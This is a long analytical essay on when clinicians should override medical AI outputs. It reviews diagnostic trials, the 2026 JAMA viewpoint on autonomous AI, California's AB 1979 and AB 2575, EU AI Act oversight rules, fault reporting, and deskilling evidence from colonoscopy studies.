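In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not, because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the AI predictions and their own readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI would usually be better than assigning it to both.

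In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about the same as a control group with conventional resources, while GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the control group. The researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt but had not trained the physicians to write their own, so some of the gap may reflect poor prompts rather than physicians wrongly rejecting GPT-4's answers. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists this trial among similar ones and warns that most of them use simulated cases.

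*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes two larger reviews with similar findings. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's results when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. These results would be expected if people override AI too often or for poor reasons.

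#### Breast screening

Trials in real care mostly test whether clinicians do better with AI than without it. The largest randomised one is Sweden's MASAI trial. Its final results, published in January 2026 by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, cover nearly 106,000 women. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists screen better with AI than without it, but it had no group in which AI decided alone.

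*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides rare data on overrides. The German study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the tool. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it.

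The tool tagged some mammograms as normal from the start. It also issued an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the tool rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted an alert | 541 | 204 | 38% |
| Radiologists recalled a woman despite a "normal" tag | 1,905 | 20 | 1% |

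These radiologists clearly did well to change their minds after an alert. Recalling women whose scans were tagged "normal" found 20 cancers but also led to 1,885 needless recalls, or about 94 for each cancer. In some of these cases, the radiologist who was suspicious had not seen the tag. Many women would accept those odds, since a recall usually means further imaging and an undetected cancer can be fatal, but a screening programme should be aware of the trade-off. Radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers than the group without it, and their recalls were 2.5% lower. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if every "normal" tag had been final, they would still have found 16.7% more cancers, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

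The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to judge, because a woman who is not recalled has no further tests. Any cancer she has appears only at a later screening or when she develops symptoms.

#### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own. Its AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the notes as the officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

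Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped patients in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 2025 they assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Officers made better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. A modest benefit to patients remains possible, because failures were rare and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of them.

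In the same trial, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 rejections included all 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, at least 190 were of advice the panel had not objected to.

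The panel considered only 28.4% of the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice justified. The other decisions didn't necessarily harm patients, because a doctor reviewing notes later can't see everything the officer saw, and safe advice may be unaffordable or unnecessary. Still, it seems unlikely that most of these rejections helped.

### The JAMA viewpoint

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in the cognitive tasks of gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

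The argument has two steps. The first is that AI is already better than physicians at these tasks, or soon will be. Medical Economics lists some of the evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who worked on 302 of them. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care. The second step is that physicians who supervise a better system will make its results worse, because people tend to reject advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate. According to the viewpoint, this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, and physicians may also lose skill as they rely on AI.

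The first step is stronger than many physicians admit, and the models have improved since most of these studies. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports on a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of 76 real emergency cases. Two attending doctors did so in 55% and 50% of the cases. However, the model and the doctors worked from text, and Narang (2026) points out that clinical practice also depends on what doctors see and hear.

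The second step depends on how physicians behave, which can change. A physician who never overrides a better tool does no worse than the tool, and one who overrides it only on strong new evidence does better. The experiments show that people generally don't manage this. There is little evidence on whether clinicians could learn to do it, perhaps from feedback on their past overrides. By the viewpoint's own account, most of its evidence comes from simulations, and legal, regulatory and payment rules limit tests of AI alone on real patients.

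#### The authors' interests

Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI. His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The Khoslas in particular stand to gain if regulators stop requiring a physician's supervision. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, written with a co-author, Vinod Khosla argued that doctors should not always have the final say, and he disclosed his investment in his son's company.

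These ties are a reason to check which studies the viewpoint selected and how it describes them, but they don't make the studies wrong. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the physician Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that doctors' overrides could plausibly worsen outcomes.

#### The American Medical Association's reply

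John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded to the viewpoint in an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). He said he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. He maintained that physicians currently have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to leave their treatment to a language model. On LinkedIn, he wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", but that medicine is more than a collection of them.

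If an AI tool is better at the diagnosis, a physician who wrongly rejects its output harms the patient, whatever else the physician does well. Whyte is right that medicine is more than diagnosis, but this doesn't answer the viewpoint's claim about overrides. His objections to its evidence are more damaging. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that he criticised the viewpoint for relying on simulations and unblinded studies, and cited research in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast was for four years ahead.

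Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, urges caution for another reason in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He draws on medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care. The Kenyan trial shows why that experience matters, because diagnoses and treatment plans improved but the rate of treatment failure did not clearly fall.

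### What would remain of a duty to challenge

If the viewpoint is right that AI alone outperforms the average physician who supervises it, clinicians who second-guess every diagnosis would harm more patients than they help. They would still have good reason to challenge an output when the tool lacks a fact, has malfunctioned or has been given the wrong goal, because its average accuracy is a poor guide to such cases.

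A tool can use only the information it receives. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, examined an infant with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, which the AI tool that double-checks her work could not have heard. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri credits the tool, which belongs to Penda, and says she would have missed the defect on any other day. When a clinician has a fact that the tool lacks, it is often best to enter it first and see whether the output changes, because the tool may weigh it better than the clinician would. If the tool cannot accept the fact, as when an X-ray reader has no way to take in a 2023 film, the clinician has to weigh it.

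Patients' wishes can justify rejecting a recommendation even if the diagnosis behind it is correct, as when a frail patient declines a biopsy. The framework the American Medical Association released with the Digital Medicine Society that August makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals and preferences, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. This work may not need a physician. Prasad suggests that an oncology nurse with a good bedside manner might do some of it better, and an AI system could also ask patients what they want. But someone has to be able to stop the recommended treatment when the patient refuses it.

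An unusual case is a more dangerous reason to reject an output, because clinicians can persuade themselves that almost any patient is unusual. Suppose that for a known group, such as people with a rare anatomy, the tool is right only 60% of the time and the clinician 75%. If their errors are independent, the clinician is right in two-thirds of disagreements and should normally prevail. Applying this reasoning requires evidence about the group from before the disagreement. The viewpoint itself cites studies in which physicians matched or exceeded AI in cases with atypical features. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the tool found eight of 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found about 10. That difference is too small to support a rule, but it is enough to justify collecting more data.

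Finally, the tool may not be working as intended. It may have received another patient's blood results, or a new version may flag twice as many films as the last one. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the AI tool to some officers who were supposed to work without it. Clinicians can often notice this kind of failure without being better at diagnosis than the tool. If a deterioration score is based on a heart rate of zero but the patient is talking, the nurse has good reason to reject it.

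Hospitals could find out which of these reasons justify overriding the AI by recording each override, the reason for it and what later proved correct. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, a type of override is worth keeping when more than half are right. A hospital would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a type that is right 60% of the time from one that is right half the time. It would also have to follow up patients whose flags clinicians dismissed, because otherwise it would mostly learn the outcomes of overrides that led to a test.

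## The practical power to reject an output

A right to reject an AI output is of little use without time, information, authority and protection from reprisal, and the employer largely controls all four. A nurse can have good reasons to reject a deterioration alert but follow it anyway because the shift is too busy for a proper check, the software does not show which readings it used, or the protocol requires a doctor's permission that takes an hour to get. The nurse may also have seen a colleague disciplined after a similar disagreement.

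### Time

Suppose a clinician receives 60 drafts or alerts a day and needs two minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in total. If the schedule allows only 30 minutes, the clinician can check each for 30 seconds, or check 15 properly and leave the other 45 unchecked. Thirty seconds is too short for most people even to read a 200-word note, which takes about 50 seconds. If the outputs are notes with serious errors as frequent as in the University of California, Davis pilot's drafts, about three of the 60 contain a serious error.

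The employer can pay for the missing 90 minutes, cut the number of outputs, or decide which ones nobody has to check. Paying is expensive, because in a department of ten such clinicians the missing time adds up to 15 hours a day, or two full shifts. Prioritising helps less than it seems to, because if 12 of the 60 outputs are high-risk and get two minutes each, only six minutes remain for the other 48, or 7.5 seconds each. A manager who accepts this should put in writing that staff will not review the low-risk outputs, so that an inquiry can ask the manager to defend that choice.

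The worst arrangement is to keep the 30-minute schedule and let clinicians sign a whole list of drafts with one click. The log would show 60 approvals by a named professional but no evidence that the professional had read any of the drafts.

### Information

To challenge an output, a clinician has to know that software produced it, what data the software used and how often it is wrong for similar patients. This information has to be on the screen when they decide, because clinicians are unlikely to read a long manual during a night shift. If the screen shows that a deterioration score used a heart rate of zero, a nurse can reject the score in seconds, whereas a nurse who sees only "high risk" has to examine the patient and search the record to reach the same conclusion.

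### Authority

A clinician has the authority to reject an output if the hospital's rules permit it and the software makes it possible. A hospital can permit overrides in its rules and still discourage them, for instance with software that lets clinicians accept an alert in one click but requires a typed reason and a second signature to dismiss it. Some extra steps are sensible, but requiring a typed reason to dismiss every trivial alert mostly teaches staff to click "accept".

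The hospital also has to settle who decides when professionals disagree. If a nurse thinks a sepsis alert is false and the doctor wants to follow it, the nurse may have only the right to a prompt second assessment, which is still useful, including overnight.

### Protection from reprisal

Reprisal can mean a warning, dismissal, worse shifts, or a low place on a dashboard that ranks staff by how often they accept the software's advice. But protection from reprisal can't mean immunity. A clinician who rejects a correct alert or accepts a wrong one without examining the patient should have to answer for it. Clinicians need to know that their employer will judge the care they gave, whether or not they agreed with the software.

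### What doctors and nurses report

The General Medical Council commissioned Community Research to interview UK doctors who had used AI in the previous 12 months, including about what they do when they disagree with an output. Many felt confident overriding AI if necessary and thought that they remained responsible for the patient. Some did not trust the accuracy of their diagnostic and decision-support systems and spent longer checking the results, so they doubted that the tools saved time.

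Many of the doctors were also unsure which of their tools were AI, so they couldn't feel confident about overriding those they hadn't identified. They had often chosen to use generative AI themselves, but their workplaces had adopted the diagnostic systems. The interviewees came from the respondents to the Alan Turing Institute's survey, and those who used generative AI were keen on it, so more reluctant users might have sounded less sure.

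Nurses in California describe much less freedom. Several of their disputes are with Kaiser Permanente, a large health system that both insures and treats its members. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, July 2026) reported call-centre nurses' complaints that AI and workplace surveillance tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson (*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026) that because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. A nurse whose employer scores every call has a reason to keep calls smooth and short, even when the patient's answers do not fit what the software suggests.

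In March 2026, about 2,400 Kaiser mental health therapists in Northern California called a one-day strike, and about 23,000 nurses joined in sympathy, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. The therapists' union complained that Kaiser had moved the phone screening of patients from licensed professionals to staff who needed only a high school diploma. It also objected to an app that let patients screen themselves. Jess Metzinger, a therapist, said the app had replaced a 15-minute call with some yes-or-no questions. The union wanted the contract language its members in Southern California already had, which limits AI to documentation and other background tasks. Metzinger said Kaiser had refused because it wanted flexibility.

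Kaiser accused the union of a "false narrative". It said that AI does not replace human assessment or make care decisions, and that many AI tools could give clinicians more time with patients. It also said it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had never carried out a reduction in force among its mental health clinicians in Northern California. Both accounts could be true, since an employer can hire more therapists and still take them out of the first conversation. If it does, and no other licensed clinician takes part, no clinician is there to reject the result.

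Vinasco (2026), in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, reported that nurses picketed Kaiser again on 1 September over short staffing as well as AI protections. The two demands are connected, because nurses on an understaffed ward have no time to check AI outputs. These accounts come from people in a labour dispute, and they don't establish how often a nurse has tried to reject an output and been refused, but they are better evidence of what nurses want from the law.

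### California's AB 1979

The California Nurses Association, the union behind those September pickets, also sponsored AB 1979, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. This requirement protects nurses and therapists as well as doctors, within the scope of their licences. The Act places no such duty on the companies that build the tools.

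The Act does not define "reasonable steps". On an ordinary reading, they would include a working override button, training on the tool's limits and a policy that permits disagreement. It is unclear whether they also include enough time to review each output, because the Act sets no minimum review time and does not mention batch approval. A nurse could argue that someone with 30 seconds for each alert has no real ability to judge it, and a licensing board might well agree, but a hospital could reply that it never stopped anyone from taking longer.

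The Act is more definite about what AI may not do. An organisation may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. Trainees on supervised courses may still use AI tools. The ban on directing unlicensed staff could affect arrangements like the one the Kaiser therapists described, but only if the phone screening legally requires a licence and AI directs the people who do it.

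The Act exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, which clearly includes an automatic reminder. A scribe's draft that includes an assessment and a plan probably isn't exempt, but the Act's main duty covers it only if the scribe also counts as decision support. A clinician with 60 drafts to sign may therefore have less protection than one with 60 alerts.

#### What the legislature took out

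The final duty is much weaker than the one the bill started with.

| Version | Main rule on professional judgement |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | No AI for tasks that replace professional judgement |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on an output; the organisation must ensure that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on one |
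| 2 July, kept in the Act | Reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

The March version of AB 1979, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), went too far. In its letter to the bill's author (*AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026), the California Hospital Association objected that this version would ban early sepsis alerts, drafted discharge instructions and AI summaries for patient handovers between shifts. A ban on sepsis alerts could lead to deaths, and the legislature was right to drop it. The association later became neutral on the bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

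Dropping the late-April version is harder to defend. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), that version would have required the organisation to ensure that a professional actually exercised judgement. A hospital whose staff signed everything unread would have broken that rule, but under the Act it can answer that its staff were free to disagree.

Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, defended it with a 2023 experiment on biased AI, according to the Medical Board of California's analysis of the July version. The experiment's figures match those of the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians did worse even though they were already free to disagree with the AI. This result is stronger evidence for better tools and better checking than for a right to override.

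#### Who enforces it

The Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart handles violations by physicians. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant board can also ask a court for an injunction or restraining order. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) notes that boards and enforcement agencies keep their other legal remedies. These presumably include the state health department's powers over the hospitals it licenses.

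The Act protects clinicians' judgement but gives them no procedure for complaining about an employer. A licensing board can discipline a physician who owns a small practice, but the executive who sets a hospital's review times may have no clinical licence for a board to act against.

### The protection that Newsom vetoed

A second bill from the same union, AB 2575, would have given clinicians such a procedure. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented the two bills as together defending nurses' professional judgement and holding corporations accountable for their AI. Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the same day he signed AB 1979.

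The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against workers "based solely on" their overriding an output or relying on one. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that forbade overrides. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued citations and sued.

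The bill would also have barred developers and hospitals sued by patients from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between their own conduct and the harm. They could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault.

Earlier drafts would have given clinicians information as well. The bill digests published by CalMatters describe a right to ask for an inventory of every decision-support system in use and a summary of how each one generates its outputs. Employers would have had to tell staff about this right when hiring them and every year afterwards. A still earlier draft required a written notice that workers may override an output when the standard of care demands it. The inventory would have helped anyone who, like many of the doctors in the UK interviews, cannot tell which of their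 tools are AI. The legislature removed all of this before the final vote. (SB 503, another Californian law signed that day, requires developers to give documentation to the organisations that use their tools.)

The bill still faced opposition from the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and from the hospitals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* shows that the Senate refused to pass it on 28 August, with 18 votes for and 10 against, and then agreed to reconsider. The bill passed three days later.

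Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely" standard was impractical as a matter of evidence and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

The first objection is fair, though the fault came from a compromise in which the legislature added the word "solely" by amendment (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). An employer could then have defeated a complaint by finding any second reason, such as late paperwork. On the second objection, the bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But an employer accused of retaliation would often say that the override was bad care, and the commissioner would find it difficult to tell whether that reason was genuine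 without judging the care. A new bill could let the commissioner ask the worker's licensing board for an opinion.

Clinicians in California have some protection. The state's Health and Safety Code already forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, so a nurse who formally reports a faulty tool may be safer than one who quietly overrides it. From July 2027, a third law, SB 947, will also stop employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. That should help a nurse with a poor dashboard score, but not one whose manager objects to being contradicted.

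### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that a person can understand, question, override or stop the AI. Article 14 covers how developers must build these systems, and Article 26 covers how organisations that use them, such as hospitals, must run them.

| | Article 14: developers | Article 26: hospitals | California's AB 1979: care providers |
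|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not mentioned | Give overseers the "necessary support"; no minimum time | No minimum time |
| Information | Let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Follow the instructions for use; choose overseers with competence and training | Not specified |
| Authority | Make it possible to disregard, override or reverse any output | Choose overseers with the necessary authority | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement |
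| Protection from reprisal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Stopping the tool | Provide a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend the system if it may present a risk, and tell the developer and the authorities | Not mentioned |

The EU AI Act is stronger than California's law on information and on stopping a tool, and clinicians can cite the word "authority" in Article 26. A hospital that made a junior nurse responsible for overseeing a system, but required a consultant's permission for every override, would struggle to show that the nurse had that authority. The Act is nearly as vague as California's law about time for oversight. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a clinician who only disagrees with an output has not reported a breach.

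None of this helps clinicians yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for emergency patient triage, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

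The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if EU law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment, so the X-ray tool would be covered. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative normally would not be. The Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the deadline, unless their design changes significantly later. A hospital that buys an X-ray tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without either article applying.

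The rules for devices could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. Oversight would then depend on what the EU wrote into its device legislation.

### After a rejection

Rejecting an output does not supply the right answer, so the clinician's first duty is to answer the question another way. The nurse who rejects a score based on a heart rate of zero still has to take the patient's pulse and decide whether the patient is getting worse. A radiologist who doubts a "clear" result might ask a colleague to read the film without seeing the software's answer. The clinician should then mark the output as rejected in the record. Otherwise the next shift may find a high-risk score with no comment and start the treatment that the nurse had decided against.

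#### Reporting the fault

An expected false alarm, such as a nipple shadow that the software marks as a nodule, only needs to be counted in the log. A fault that could harm another patient needs a report, such as data from the wrong patient, a run of similar misses, or a sudden change after an update. The report should include the time, the software version, the input, the output, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. It should also include whether other patients may be affected, because a broken data feed for a whole ward is more serious than one disconnected sensor.

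The hospital needs the fault report first, since it can warn other staff the same day. The developer needs it because a fault that appears once a year in one hospital may appear every week across 200 hospitals. The device regulator can make the developer act. In the UK, clinicians can report problems with a device, including software, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme.

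Under US federal regulations on device reporting, a hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a death, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. If a nurse prevents such harm by overriding a faulty output, the hospital has no duty to report the error, but it should do so anyway. A manufacturer that learns of a malfunction must report it to the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so a voluntary report from the hospital can lead to a mandatory one. These rules do not cover software that is not legally a device, so the hospital and the developer are left to deal with its faults.

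A clinician who reports a fault should hear what came of it, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

#### Suspending the tool

Each clinician should be able to disregard the tool for the patient in front of them. Switching it off for a whole department is a bigger decision, because other patients may be benefiting from it. The hospital should name someone who can make that decision at any hour and agree beforehand on what would trigger it.

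A trigger can be a simple count of flags. In the low-risk group from the earlier table, the imaginary X-ray tool flags about 11% of films. A department that reads 200 films a day should expect around 22 flags, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 35. A day with 40 flags is a reason to compare the tool's results with the radiologists' own before anyone continues to rely on it. Too few flags would also be a warning, and a shortfall is more dangerous because staff are unlikely to complain about it.

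Some faults justify suspending a tool after a single case. If the tool has attached one patient's result to another patient's film, the hospital should stop using it until someone has found the cause and checked the other films from the same period. Staff then have to read those films, and all new ones, without the tool, so the hospital can safely suspend it only if they still have the skill to do that.

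## Keeping the skill to practise without the tool

Radiologists need to be able to read films unaided even while the X-ray tool is running. They can dismiss a flag as a nipple shadow only after reading the film themselves. Having the time and authority to reject an output is of little use to a radiologist who can no longer read films.

In the earlier example, the tool reads 92% of X-rays correctly and the clinician 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the tool is about 2.9 times as likely to be right. If the clinician's accuracy falls to 60%, the tool is about 7.7 times as likely to be right. Of the 80 X-rays in every 1,000 that the tool gets wrong, the clinician now reads 48 correctly instead of 64. At 50%, the clinician is guessing and checks the tool no better than a coin toss would. Even if AI alone turns out to diagnose better than the physicians who supervise it, somebody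 has to read the films when it breaks down.

### How clinicians lose a skill or never gain it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, because a tool now does the work. *Ontological deskilling* summarises an account by Heudel and colleagues, who describe clinicians practising less, relying more on the tool for thinking, and monitoring the task instead of doing it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes the harm to many acts of delegation adding up, though each may be reasonable and even efficient. A radiologist who lets the tool clear the easy films saves time every day, but after a few years will have looked closely at thousands fewer normal chest X-rays.

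Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. According to Cottingham (2026), writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and colleagues think it happens when AI supplies answers before students have reasoned for themselves, students don't learn which outputs need checking, and they stop noticing their own uncertainty. A training programme can easily overlook never-skilling if it examines trainees only with the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, cites a study in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis on 55% of brain MRI scans with AI and 30% without it.

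Experienced clinicians can have similar gaps. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a clinician with long general experience who meets a condition they have rarely seen. They may never learn to recognise it alone if the tool always identifies it first.

Clinicians can also learn the tool's mistakes, a problem Berzin and Topol call mis-skilling. A trainee who sees the X-ray tool clear several films with a faint shadow behind the collarbone may come to regard such shadows as normal, and will then miss them without the tool too. In principle, more practice cures deskilling, but it would only reinforce this mistake. To correct it, the trainee needs to find out what the shadows really were.

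*AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as the easiest of these problems to see, because clinicians' results can be compared with their earlier ones. But that comparison shows deskilling only if somebody measures the clinicians' work without the tool. Colonoscopy is the only field where researchers have done this repeatedly.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer.

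Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the system then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The main analysis compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations while staff got used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

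Before AI arrived, they found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk said the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

#### The objections

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the main criticisms, starting with differences between the two groups of patients. Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have one. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. Adjusting for the reason for the examination was harder, because the researchers did not know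 it for 37% of patients.

The number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried endoscopists could find fewer growths, and the researchers had no record of how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. But some of the extra examinations replaced screening, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations did. The change in which patients had colonoscopies is probably a bigger problem.

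The results on AI days add to this suspicion. With AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI had made the endoscopists worse without it. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists working without it have already lost some of their skill through using it.

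The fall was very uneven. Rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. They fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at those centres.

The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%. The fall was not statistically significant, and critics also cite this as evidence against real skill loss, but their objection is weak because the fall is in line with the main result. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. That is more reassuring, but they were so rare that the study couldn't rule out a fall of nearly half.

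#### The researchers' reply

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among the readers who wrote to the journal about the study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that only high-quality trials could determine whether the effect was real. They also argued that the effect was plausible, because heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying and other researchers have suggested that endoscopists look around the image less when AI is on.

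### What later studies found

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a prospective trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

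| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear sign that they kept the gain.

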